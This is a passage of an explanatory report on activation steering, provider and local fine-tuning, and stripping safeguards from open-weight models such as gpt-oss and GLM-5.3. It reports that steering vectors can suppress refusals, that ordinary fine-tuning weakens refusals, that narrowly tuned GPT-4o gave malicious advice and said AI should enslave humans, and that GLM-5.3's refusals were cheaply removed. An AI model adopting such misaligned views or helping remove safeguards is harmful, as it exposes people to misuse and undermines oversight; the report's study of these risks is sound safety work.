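| Gemma-2-9B | Prompt | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| | Mean difference | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| | RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Prompt | 3.08 | 3.36 | 3.27 |
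| | Mean difference | 2.69 | 2.70 | 0.14 |
| | RePS | 2.79 | 2.74 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompt | 3.33 | 3.50 | 3.21 |
| | Mean difference | 2.68 | 2.83 | 0.16 |
| | RePS | 2.87 | 2.78 | 1.00 |

A simple vector matched prompting on Gemma when steering for a general quality, and came fairly close on the other two models. It had almost no effect on exact wording, where Gemma scored 0.07 without steering. A prompt can name the required word, whereas a mean-difference vector pushes every token in the same general direction. Raising the steering strength λ didn't solve the problem, because past a moderate level the answers became less fluent and followed the request less well.

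This also helps reconcile the two benchmarks' results. The concepts in *AxBench*, many of them quite specific, come from lists of sparse autoencoder features, and the mean-difference vector did poorly on them. A trait like formality is closer to SteerEval's broadest level, where vectors do best.

### Vectors that imitate a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte, at Nokia Bell Labs, narrowed the gap by studying what a prompt does inside a model. They had a model write an answer with a steering prompt, then ran the same answer through the model without the prompt. The difference between the two hidden states at each token is the change the prompt made. These changes were large at some tokens and tiny at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same change at every token.

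They therefore let the strength depend on the hidden state at each token i:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + λ × g(hᵢ) × v, where g(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights and b is a single number. Training adjusts w, b and v until the steered hidden states resemble the ones the prompt produced. If w·h + b is negative at some token, g is zero and the model runs unchanged there. The strongest version applies this steering at every layer.

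On *AxBench*, the imitation scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 on the larger one, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting, but relevance dropped noticeably on the smaller model. In a test of three personality traits, the imitation also scored higher than the prompt on all three models at equal coherence, by about 12 points on Qwen2.5-7B (83.9 to 71.6) but only about a point on the two Llama models.

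Format instructions were harder to imitate with activation steering. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of them when they were in the prompt and at most 71.9% with steering alone. Some of these instructions specify a detail, such as the number of sections, that a vector for one attribute can't represent.

Combining the two methods worked better than either alone. Adding a single-layer version of the imitation to the prompt raised accuracy from 85.7% to 93.1% on Gemma-2-9B and from 61.8% to 85.5% on Mistral-7B, although Mistral's coherence score fell from 81.5 to 75.5. This is one of the clearest gains for someone who has access to the model's weights. The method needs a prompt that already works at least some of the time, because it learns from the prompt's successes.

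### Costs to other abilities

*AxBench* checks only fluency and relevance, so a method can score well while damaging a model's arithmetic or its handling of dangerous requests. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and checked for such damage with eleven measures, including general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. No activation method, at any strength they tried, beat their best prompting method at expressing the target concept without doing more damage on average.

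For example, Heyman and Vandeputte's imitation method, at its best overall setting, made the concept much more visible, but the eleven measures fell by an average of 11% of their range on the smaller model and 12% on the larger one. On 50 concepts with the smaller model, the method raised the concept score by 1.31 points out of 2 and lowered relevance by 0.48 points, while prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11.

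An average of eleven measures depends on how much weight each one gets, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random weightings. Prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of them. When they drew weightings that put most of the weight on a few measures, prompting remained unbeaten in 89% of them for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. Someone who cares about only one or two abilities might therefore do better with an activation method.

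Raj approached the same problem by setting a limit on the damage and asking how much steering was still possible. For each of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, Raj looked for the most effective λ that kept losses on three standard benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then tested that setting on new questions.

| Permitted loss | Combinations with a usable λ | Still passed on new questions | Share |
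|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The change in behaviour nearly always carried over to new questions. Most failures came from exceeding the limit on lost ability, though the test was strict enough that some failures at 1 point may be statistical noise.

Settings that passed those three benchmarks could still weaken abilities that Raj had left out of the selection. At the 3-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.24 points. Each condition used only 64 problems, so the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases, but an average drop of that size is a serious loss.

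Raj also found that steering worked less well when models wrote freely instead of choosing between two answers. On a scale from 0 to 4, flattery changed as intended, scoring 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 with none and 2.77 with positive steering. Hallucination rose slightly, from 1.86 to about 2.08, with steering in either direction.

Some side effects arise because a vector captures a broader tendency than the engineer intended. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tested a vector meant to stop Qwen3-4B from abandoning correct answers when a user challenged them. The vector cut the rate at which this happened from 6.1% to zero, but it made the model less likely to change its answers in general. The rate at which the model corrected its wrong answers also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and overall accuracy didn't change. Applying the vector only when a second predictor indicated that the first answer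 was right raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points. On another open-weight model, OLMo-2 7B, the vector did no better than a random one.

### Clarifying questions in Llama and Claude

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) shows what access to models' internals adds when researchers compare models from different companies. The study gave six models the same requests, including 100 that conflicted mildly with common values, such as a message with an unkind premise. Claude Opus 4.7 replied with a clarifying question 60% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 42% of the time, while the other four did so at most 5% of the time.

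The investigation of Claude had to stop at that observation. Four of the six models, including Claude, have no public weights, and of the other two, only Llama's published weights matched the version in the test. Jalal-Kamali split the 100 requests in half and recorded Llama's hidden states on one half, just before it began to respond. Jalal-Kamali then subtracted the average hidden state for requests Llama answered from the average for requests it responded to with a question. Jalal-Kamali scaled the resulting steering vector to length 1 and added it at layer 40 of 80 while Llama responded to the other 50 requests.

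| λ | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | +3 | +6 | +12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions (%) | 0 | 4 | 16 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 86 |

As λ went from −3 to +3, the rate rose by 34 points, or nearly 6 points per unit. Between −12 and −6 it rose by less than 1 point per unit, because a rate can't go below zero, so a single slope describes the middle of the range better than the ends. The strongest pushes were about as large as the hidden state, which had a typical length of 12.1, but the answers remained fluent and on topic.

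Jalal-Kamali then removed the direction instead of adding to it. With v̂ as the vector of length 1, the operation is:

h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

This subtracts the hidden state's component along v̂, and Jalal-Kamali applied it at every layer. Clarifying questions fell from 21 of 50 to 9, and from 23 of 50 to 5 when the two halves of the data swapped roles. Removing a random direction barely changed the rate. Much of the behaviour in Llama therefore depends on this direction, although the model still asked some questions after it was removed.

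Together, the two experiments provide good evidence about what causes this behaviour, which observing Claude's answers could not. They are weaker evidence that Llama is easier to steer than Claude, because Jalal-Kamali didn't try a plain instruction to ask questions first, or to stop asking them. Such an instruction might change either model's behaviour just as much.

### What access to activations adds, and who sells it

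For everyday steering, access to activations is less useful to someone with open weights than the size of these effects suggests. A prompt usually works as well, does less damage and handles exact requirements better. A vector is useful for adjusting the strength of a behaviour continuously, adding to the effect of a good prompt, detecting concepts and testing what causes a behaviour. It can also suppress trained habits, including refusals. Almost all of this evidence comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest model in these studies is Llama 3.3 70B. None of the studies tested a leading open-weight model of late 2026, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

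These methods require some engineering but no permission. *AI Steerability 360* (2026) describes a free IBM toolkit that can change a model's activations and combine several steering methods. A standard account with a hosting company isn't enough, though. Jalal-Kamali collected Llama's ordinary answers through the host Together but used a separate copy of the weights for the activation experiments.

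Providers of closed models could offer the same control without releasing their weights by running the intervention on their own machines. Anthropic has tried this on a small scale, offering interested developers access to some of Claude's internal features in return for feedback, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future*. No general release appears to have followed, and there is no clear sign that any major provider of closed models now sells activation steering as a regular service. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has also offered a research preview. Its *Feature steering for reliable and expressive AI engineering* compares the method to fine-tuning without data, but recommends fine-tuning for adding new knowledge.

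In a blog post on steering, Goedecke suggests that large AI companies have made little use of the method because they can train a model to behave as they want and have little need to adjust it while it runs.

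## Fine-tuning through a provider and on one's own copy

Some AI companies sell customers a limited form of fine-tuning, and anyone with a downloaded model can fine-tune it on their own machines. In both cases, the model keeps its new behaviour without added instructions.

### What training changes and a prompt does not

In supervised fine-tuning, the most common method, the customer supplies prompts paired with the answers the model should give. Training makes those answers more probable by reducing a quantity called the loss:

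L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and yₜ is the token at position t in the desired answer. A desired token adds 2.30 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.1, but only 0.22 if the probability is 0.8. The training program calculates which small changes to the weights would lower the loss, makes them, and repeats this with more examples.

While a prompt changes x for one conversation, fine-tuning changes the function p, which the model applies to every later input, including inputs unlike any of the training examples. The effects of fine-tuning therefore last longer than those of a prompt, but are harder to limit to the intended inputs.

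Google Cloud advises customers to start with a prompt and to fine-tune if the prompt falls short. Training helps most with behavior that is easier to show than to describe, such as Google Cloud's example of replacing people's names with numbered labels in a chat summary. A customer can also train on far more examples than would fit in a prompt, and then use shorter, cheaper prompts. Training may add little when the customer can state the goal in a sentence. On *AxBench*, prompting the smaller Gemma model scored slightly higher than fully fine-tuning it.

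### Low-rank fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of memory. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains only a small addition to the weights. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables called matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. LoRA replaces a matrix W with:

W′ = W + BA

If W has n_out rows and n_in columns, then B has n_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n_in columns. The rank, r, is a small number that the person training the model chooses.

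Suppose W has three rows and three columns, and r is 1. If B is the column (1, 0, 2) and A is the row (0.1, 0, 0.3), their product is:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |

Six trained numbers determine all nine changes to W. The changes can't be arbitrary, because each row of changes is a multiple of A. A higher rank allows more varied changes but requires training more numbers.

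The saving is much larger at realistic sizes. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example of a matrix's width and uses a rank of 8. For one square matrix of that width, the counts are:

- Full fine-tuning: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 trained parameters
- LoRA: 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trained parameters

LoRA therefore trains 1/256 as many numbers. Common training methods also store about three extra numbers for each trained parameter to track recent changes. For this matrix, that adds about 50 million numbers with full fine-tuning and about 197,000 with LoRA.

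Total memory falls by less, because the machine still has to hold the original weights. In *LoRA*, Hu and colleagues (2021) cut the number of trained parameters in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000, but the memory requirement by only a factor of three. On the four models they tested, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning in quality, and the tuned models ran as fast as the originals. LoRA also suits companies that serve many customers, since they can store one shared copy of W, plus a small adapter (the trained B and A) for each customer.

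### A training job on a provider's service

OpenAI and Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, run fine-tuning jobs in much the same way:

1. **Upload.** The customer uploads a file of example conversations. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* recommends hundreds or thousands for good results and limits each file to 512 MB.
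2. **Data screening.** Microsoft checks the examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4-era models, the job fails if the content exceeds a set level of severity. The customer then learns which categories caused the failure.
3. **Training.** The provider trains the model on its own machines, and Microsoft uses LoRA for this. The customer can adjust a few settings, such as the number of passes through the data, and watch the loss and accuracy.
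4. **Safety test.** Microsoft holds simulated conversations with the tuned model and measures how often it produces harmful content. If the rate is too high, the customer can't deploy the model.
5. **Hosting.** The customer receives a name for the new model and uses it through the API. The weights stay with the provider.

These jobs can be quick. In OpenAI's sample record, a job that made ten passes through a tiny file finished about 15 minutes after the customer created it.

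The provider can refuse a fine-tuning job before training or block the finished model afterwards. Customers can't change Microsoft's thresholds for these checks, even if they have permission to relax the content filters on a finished model. In a Microsoft support forum question, *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) described a job that failed because some of its data contained violence. The customer needed those examples to build a classifier. It isn't clear from one report how common such cases are, but anyone training a model to recognise harmful text is likely to have harmful text in the data.

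Microsoft says it runs these evaluations in private workspaces, doesn't store the training data as part of them, and keeps only the final verdict. The customer still has to send its data to the provider, which a hospital or law firm may not be allowed to do.

### The same job on downloaded weights

Someone with a downloaded model also prepares examples, trains and tests, but can do all of this privately. The model's developer doesn't see the data and can't stop the training. The person running it can train every weight or only some of them, invent a new training method and inspect the model at any point.

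Hardware is the main practical limit. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, found that most of the open-weight models in their study had 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Models of that size can probably run on one graphics processor or a small cluster. Larger models cost more to train, even with LoRA. The owner also has to arrange any safety testing. If training weakens the model's refusals, nobody will notice until someone tests for it or a user finds out.

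Cloud companies also fine-tune open-weight models for customers who lack the hardware. Google Cloud offers both LoRA and full fine-tuning for models such as Llama 3.1 (*Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*). The company can limit or refuse these jobs, but the customer can take the same weights and data elsewhere.

### Who offers fine-tuning in late 2026

Besides supervised fine-tuning, some providers offer preference tuning and reinforcement fine-tuning. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to teach the model to favour the better one in each pair. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common version. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. On Google's service, the customer can combine up to 16 grading functions, and a few dozen prompts may be enough.

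The table summarises what the main services offer. Microsoft's entry is from May 2026.

| Service | Closed models | Open-weight models | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Older models, such as GPT-4.1 | None | Supervised, preference, reinforcement |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, o4-mini; GPT-5 in private preview | Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen-32B, Ministral-3B | All three, depending on the model; supervised only for open-weight models |
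| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 3.5 Flash Lite, 3.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash | Several, including Llama 3.1 | Supervised for the models listed; preference and reinforcement for some Gemini models |
| Amazon | Its own Nova models | Several, including gpt-oss and Qwen models | All three, depending on the model and service |

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Their tuned models will run only as long as the base models are available, and OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on 14 January. A company that tunes GPT-4.1 on the last day will therefore have about a week to use the result, unless it can arrange dedicated capacity.

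Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced general availability of supervised fine-tuning for three Gemini 3 models on 19 October 2026 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. Google released several Gemini 4 models over the same weeks but didn't announce fine-tuning for them.

Amazon has cut back fine-tuning for some models and expanded it for others. In June, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed seven Llama models and Claude 3 Haiku as available for fine-tuning. Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, takes no new fine-tuning jobs for models it is retiring. By the end of September, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* listed all eight as either being retired or withdrawn in the one region where customers could tune them. Anyone with a downloaded copy of Llama 3.3 can still train it.

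Bedrock also offers reinforcement fine-tuning of gpt-oss-20B, as AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* describes. In March, another Amazon service, SageMaker, added reinforcement fine-tuning for twelve more open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and Qwen2.5 72B. Customers can tune them without managing any machines, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026).

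Anthropic's public fine-tuning offer was limited to one small model, Claude 3 Haiku. *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced general availability in November 2024, and Amazon began retiring the model in March 2026. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* still state that the company "may offer" fine-tuning services, but no public service for a newer Claude model is apparent.

None of these lists includes Claude Fable 5.2, a GPT-6 model or a Gemini 4 model. Customers who want to fine-tune a closed model mostly have to choose an older or smaller one, but anyone with enough hardware can train Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best open-weight models may therefore be better starting points for fine-tuning, even though they lag behind the best closed models.

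### Research that requires the weights

Miller and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied how researchers use open-weight and closed models. They reviewed about 550 papers that mentioned one of eight open-weight model families in the title or abstract and found 258 that needed access to the weights. They also examined 137 papers that used closed models. The papers date from 2019 to 2024, and both counts include a few duplicates.

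The table shows how often the 258 papers used the weights in each way. A paper can appear in more than one row.

| Use | What researchers do | Share of papers | Possible through a closed model's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adapt a model to a task or field | 67% | In limited form |
| Examination | Study weights, activations or architecture | 27% | In limited form |
| Compression | Make a model smaller or faster | 27% | No |
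| Modification | Change its design or edit its parts | 16% | No |
| Continued pretraining | Add broad knowledge from large amounts of text | 8% | No |
| Combination | Merge models or connect text and image models | 8% | No |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measure how a model runs on particular machines | 1% | No |

The closed-model papers used much less varied methods. All 129 papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3 relied on prompting, and none fine-tuned them. Miller and colleagues had to search separately to find eight papers that fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 through OpenAI's API.

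Most of the fine-tuning in the open-weight papers would not have been possible through that API. Some researchers had too much data for the 512 MB limit, and others changed the training method itself, which customers can't do with a closed model. Researchers at the University of Virginia and Princeton, for example, developed a simpler way to train models on human preferences and tested it on two open-weight models.

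Hosted fine-tuning was enough when researchers only needed to see how training affected a model's answers. One team trained GPT-3 and Llama-1 on invented statements of the form "A is B", and neither model could reliably infer that "B is A". The data contained only 3,600 examples, so the API could handle it. Researchers who tuned GPT-3.5 for the bar exam had more trouble, because OpenAI's documentation and API limited how well they could interpret the settings they had changed.

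Miller and colleagues looked for uses that need weights and left out papers that only prompted an open-weight model, so their percentages can't show how people use open-weight models in general. Some uses needed the weights only because of what providers offered at the time. For example, OpenAI added DPO after researchers had written the papers, but Miller and colleagues still count it as an open-weight use. Providers can also reduce access, as OpenAI did when it cut the data limit from 1 GB to 512 MB during the project.

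The evidence is stronger for compression, hardware tests and new training methods, which require control that no ordinary API provides. A hosted service may be enough for a business that wants a consistent format or tone, as long as the provider keeps offering it.

### Weaker refusals after ordinary training

Fine-tuning can change behaviour that the customer did not intend to change. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) showed this in OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, tuned through the API, and in Meta's open-weight Llama-2. A handful of examples designed to undermine the models' safety training made them less likely to refuse harmful requests.

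The researchers also trained the models on harmless data, including Alpaca, a widely used set of about 52,000 instructions and answers. This also weakened refusals, though less than the hostile examples did. A likely reason is that such data rewards the model for answering and contains little that would keep it refusing. The loss measures only how well the model reproduces the examples, so it doesn't rise if the model's behavior gets worse in situations the examples don't cover.

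The experiments' findings about particular models and services are now dated. Providers have since added checks like Microsoft's, and the results can't show how often customers' training weakens refusals today. They do show that such training can weaken refusals even when the weights are unpublished. The closed model lost some of its safety training in the same way as the open-weight one, although its provider could still block or withdraw the fine-tuned model. Deliberate removal of safeguards is a separate matter, since someone who intends it will choose the data and method for that purpose.

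### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a stranger side effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. When they then asked the tuned model open-ended questions unrelated to code, it sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans.

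On eight questions, the tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The researchers chose questions that brought out the effect, so 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. Similar training had a weaker effect on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model.

Training on the same kind of insecure code didn't produce the broad misbehaviour when the user in the examples asked for the code for a security class, so the code alone was not enough to cause it. One explanation is that examples of an assistant harming an unsuspecting user strengthen a general tendency to act badly, which then affects the model's behaviour on other subjects.

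In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for causes of emergent misalignment in the training process, the original model and the data. They tried different learning schedules to see whether a model could learn the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. They found no strong case of a model scoring better on broad alignment while fitting the training data at least as well. Changing the learning schedule may therefore not be enough to prevent emergent misalignment.

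Before any narrow training, Zhang and colleagues recorded the original model's activations as it read the test questions. They could use these activations to predict detailed differences in the tuned model's scores. The scores before and after tuning also showed some signs of a positive correlation, although their averages and spread usually differed. Emergent misalignment thus seems to vary across questions partly because of the model the customer starts with.

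The researchers also measured how fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on the training prompts and on the test questions. The shifts were similar and overlapped moderately or strongly. This fits the idea that training on narrow examples moves the model in a direction that also matters for unrelated questions. It doesn't prove that the shared shift causes the misbehaviour. Proving that would require an intervention, such as removing the shift and testing the model again.

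### What a provider's checks can catch

Data screening works best when the harm is visible in the examples. A filter for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm can reject a file full of violent threats. It is unlikely to reject an ordinary instruction dataset like Alpaca, even if training on it weakens refusals. Insecure code also falls outside those four categories, although a provider could add a separate check for it.

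Testing the finished model can detect some of the damage that data screening misses, because it measures behaviour, whatever its source. If ordinary training has made a model more willing to produce violent content, simulated conversations about violence may reveal it. But a test covers a limited range of subjects and questions. Betley and colleagues' model gave acceptable answers most of the time, even to questions chosen to bring out the problem, so a short test on other subjects could easily miss it.

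Zhang and colleagues' results suggest also comparing a model's activations before and after training to look for shifts that carry over to unrelated questions. Nobody has yet shown that this works as a routine safety test, and customers of a hosted service could not run it.

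## Removing safeguards from downloaded weights, and attempts to prevent it

If fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, a provider can block the model on its own service, but nobody can block a copy on someone else's machine. Anyone who runs such a copy can also switch off any filters published with it, as Casper and colleagues point out, so only the protections in the weights remain by default.

### Refusals and the knowledge beneath them

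A language model learns most of what it knows in the main phase of training. Refusal training comes later and uses far less data. It mostly changes how the model responds to certain requests, and the knowledge needed to answer them usually stays in the weights.

This makes a model's test scores easy to misread. Suppose a model refuses a share r of dangerous questions and answers a share a of the rest correctly. Its score is:

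score = (1 − r) × a

If r is 0.98 and a is 0.60, the model scores about 1% and appears to lack the knowledge. Further training that cuts r to 0.05 raises the score to 57% without teaching the model anything new.

OpenAI saw a jump of this kind in gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a version that almost never refused unsafe requests and found that it kept its scores on general benchmarks. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer. After the researchers removed the refusals and trained the model further in biology, its score rose above their expert baseline of 20%. Some of the gain came from new skills and access to a web browser.

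Closed models have the same weakness. For their comparisons, Wallace and colleagues also used versions of OpenAI's closed o3 and o4-mini that no longer refused. OpenAI could make these versions because it has the weights, but its customers can't.

One person can remove a model's refusals and publish the result, so few others need to do it themselves. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also cite open-weight variants tuned for malicious tasks, and report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

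### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues removed its refusals and tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and computer security. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could train gpt-oss further but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

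The researchers used reinforcement learning, with the same software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. For biology, they trained gpt-oss to search the web while working on problems such as finding errors in laboratory protocols. For security, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

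They compared the result with o3 and, in biology, also with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The biology comparison used the version of o3 that did not refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the public version.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
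| Errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting of unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Professional hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both zero without hints | Not compared |

On four other biology tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols.

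The security training barely helped. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Other ways of improving the model's performance added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching published code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would risk discovery.

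OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how these results informed the decision to release the model. OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the company's "High" risk level, which in biology means meaningfully helping novices create known threats. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model stayed below High in both fields. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly so.

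### The assumptions behind the release

OpenAI's argument that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk depends on how close its researchers came to matching the worst an attacker could do. They had better training methods than most attackers would, but they list several ways they may have fallen short. Their specialist data sets were small, the tools they gave the model were simple, and they did not try restoring the dangerous documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The weights also stay available, so future attackers can use methods that did not exist in 2025.

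The argument also depends on the tests reflecting real danger. Most of them were harmless stand-ins for steps that an attacker would find difficult, and some results had margins of error of several points. A model could score below o3 on all of them and still be more useful to an attacker, for example because it is cheaper to run or easier to train.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open-weight models in their comparison, so they probably underestimated what attackers could get out of those models and overstated how much gpt-oss added.

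A more basic problem is that a developer can make the same argument for every release. If each new model scored two points above the best open-weight model before it, every release would look like a small step, but twenty releases would raise the level by forty points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and say developers should also consider absolute risk. They also expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level.

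The conclusion about gpt-oss probably holds more strongly now than in 2025, because attackers can download much stronger models. But it is no longer very reassuring about open-weight models in general, at least in computer security. In mid-2026, AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February of that year. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at the time. Its successor, GLM-5.3, surpassed it within months.

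### The case of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company judged the model so capable that it withheld the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Only selected security partners had access during that time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights of the 320-billion-parameter model under the MIT licence.

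On 29 September Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to a limited group of defenders because it could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) on its own. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities but no meaningful safeguards against misuse.

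Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, presents Anthropic's main figures alongside those CAISI published on 17 September. The two sets of scores are not on the same scale, because Anthropic counted complete exploits in single attempts, while CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit.

| Tester and test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 (13.7%) |
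| Anthropic, 100 tasks on open-source software | 4% | Claude Mythos Preview: 6% |
| CAISI, ExploitBench | 61.1% | Best US model: 100% |
| CAISI, ExploitGym | 9.4% | Best US model: 44.4% |

In Anthropic's version of ExploitBench, the models tried to build complete exploits for known bugs in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The gap of six successes is small enough to be chance, even if every attempt is treated as independent. The result supports the claim that GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview on this task, but both models failed more than 85% of the time.

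GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero on the open-source software test, but newer models had some successes, which Anthropic interprets as crossing a threshold. Four successes in a hundred is weak evidence of how large the improvement is. Still, by the standard OpenAI had applied to gpt-oss in biology, it would be hard to call a release a small addition if it does what no earlier open-weight model could.

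CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, but placed it about four months behind the best American models. That is a larger gap than Anthropic found, but the two findings are compatible because Mythos Preview was already about five months old when Anthropic made its comparison.

### The cost of removing its refusals

GLM-5.3 refuses openly harmful requests. Anthropic tried three ways of getting past these refusals in a simulated setting, with 50 trials for each variant. The model complied in 64% of trials when the method used only the text of the prompt. It complied in 92% and 100% of trials with the other two methods, which required control over how the model runs or over its weights.

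According to Vonk, Anthropic spent roughly $4,400 removing the refusals from the weights, using about 2,200 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). The altered model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions. The widely repeated figure of $1,200 is Anthropic's estimate for a team that has done this before, which would need about 600 GPU hours.

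By either figure, removing the refusals costs a tiny fraction of the budget that OpenAI assumed for its imagined attacker. OpenAI's researchers needed expensive training because they were trying to add abilities. Z.ai had already built hacking skills into GLM-5.3, so an attacker only has to pay to remove the refusals. Running the model takes data-centre hardware, which people can rent. Modified versions were online within days of the release.

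Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. According to Vonk, however, they could only try the text-based method on Claude, because Anthropic's API doesn't allow the other two. The comparison shows a benefit of keeping weights private, but not that Claude's trained refusals would last any longer if someone obtained the weights.

### Objections to Anthropic's warning

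Anthropic sells closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk argues that Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3 can be both sincere and commercially convenient. Vonk also argues that Anthropic does not mention Z.ai's two-week delay when it says the model came without meaningful safeguards. Z.ai did add protections, but people could remove them. Supporters of open models also have commercial interests. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) names Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, as a leading advocate of more open American models.

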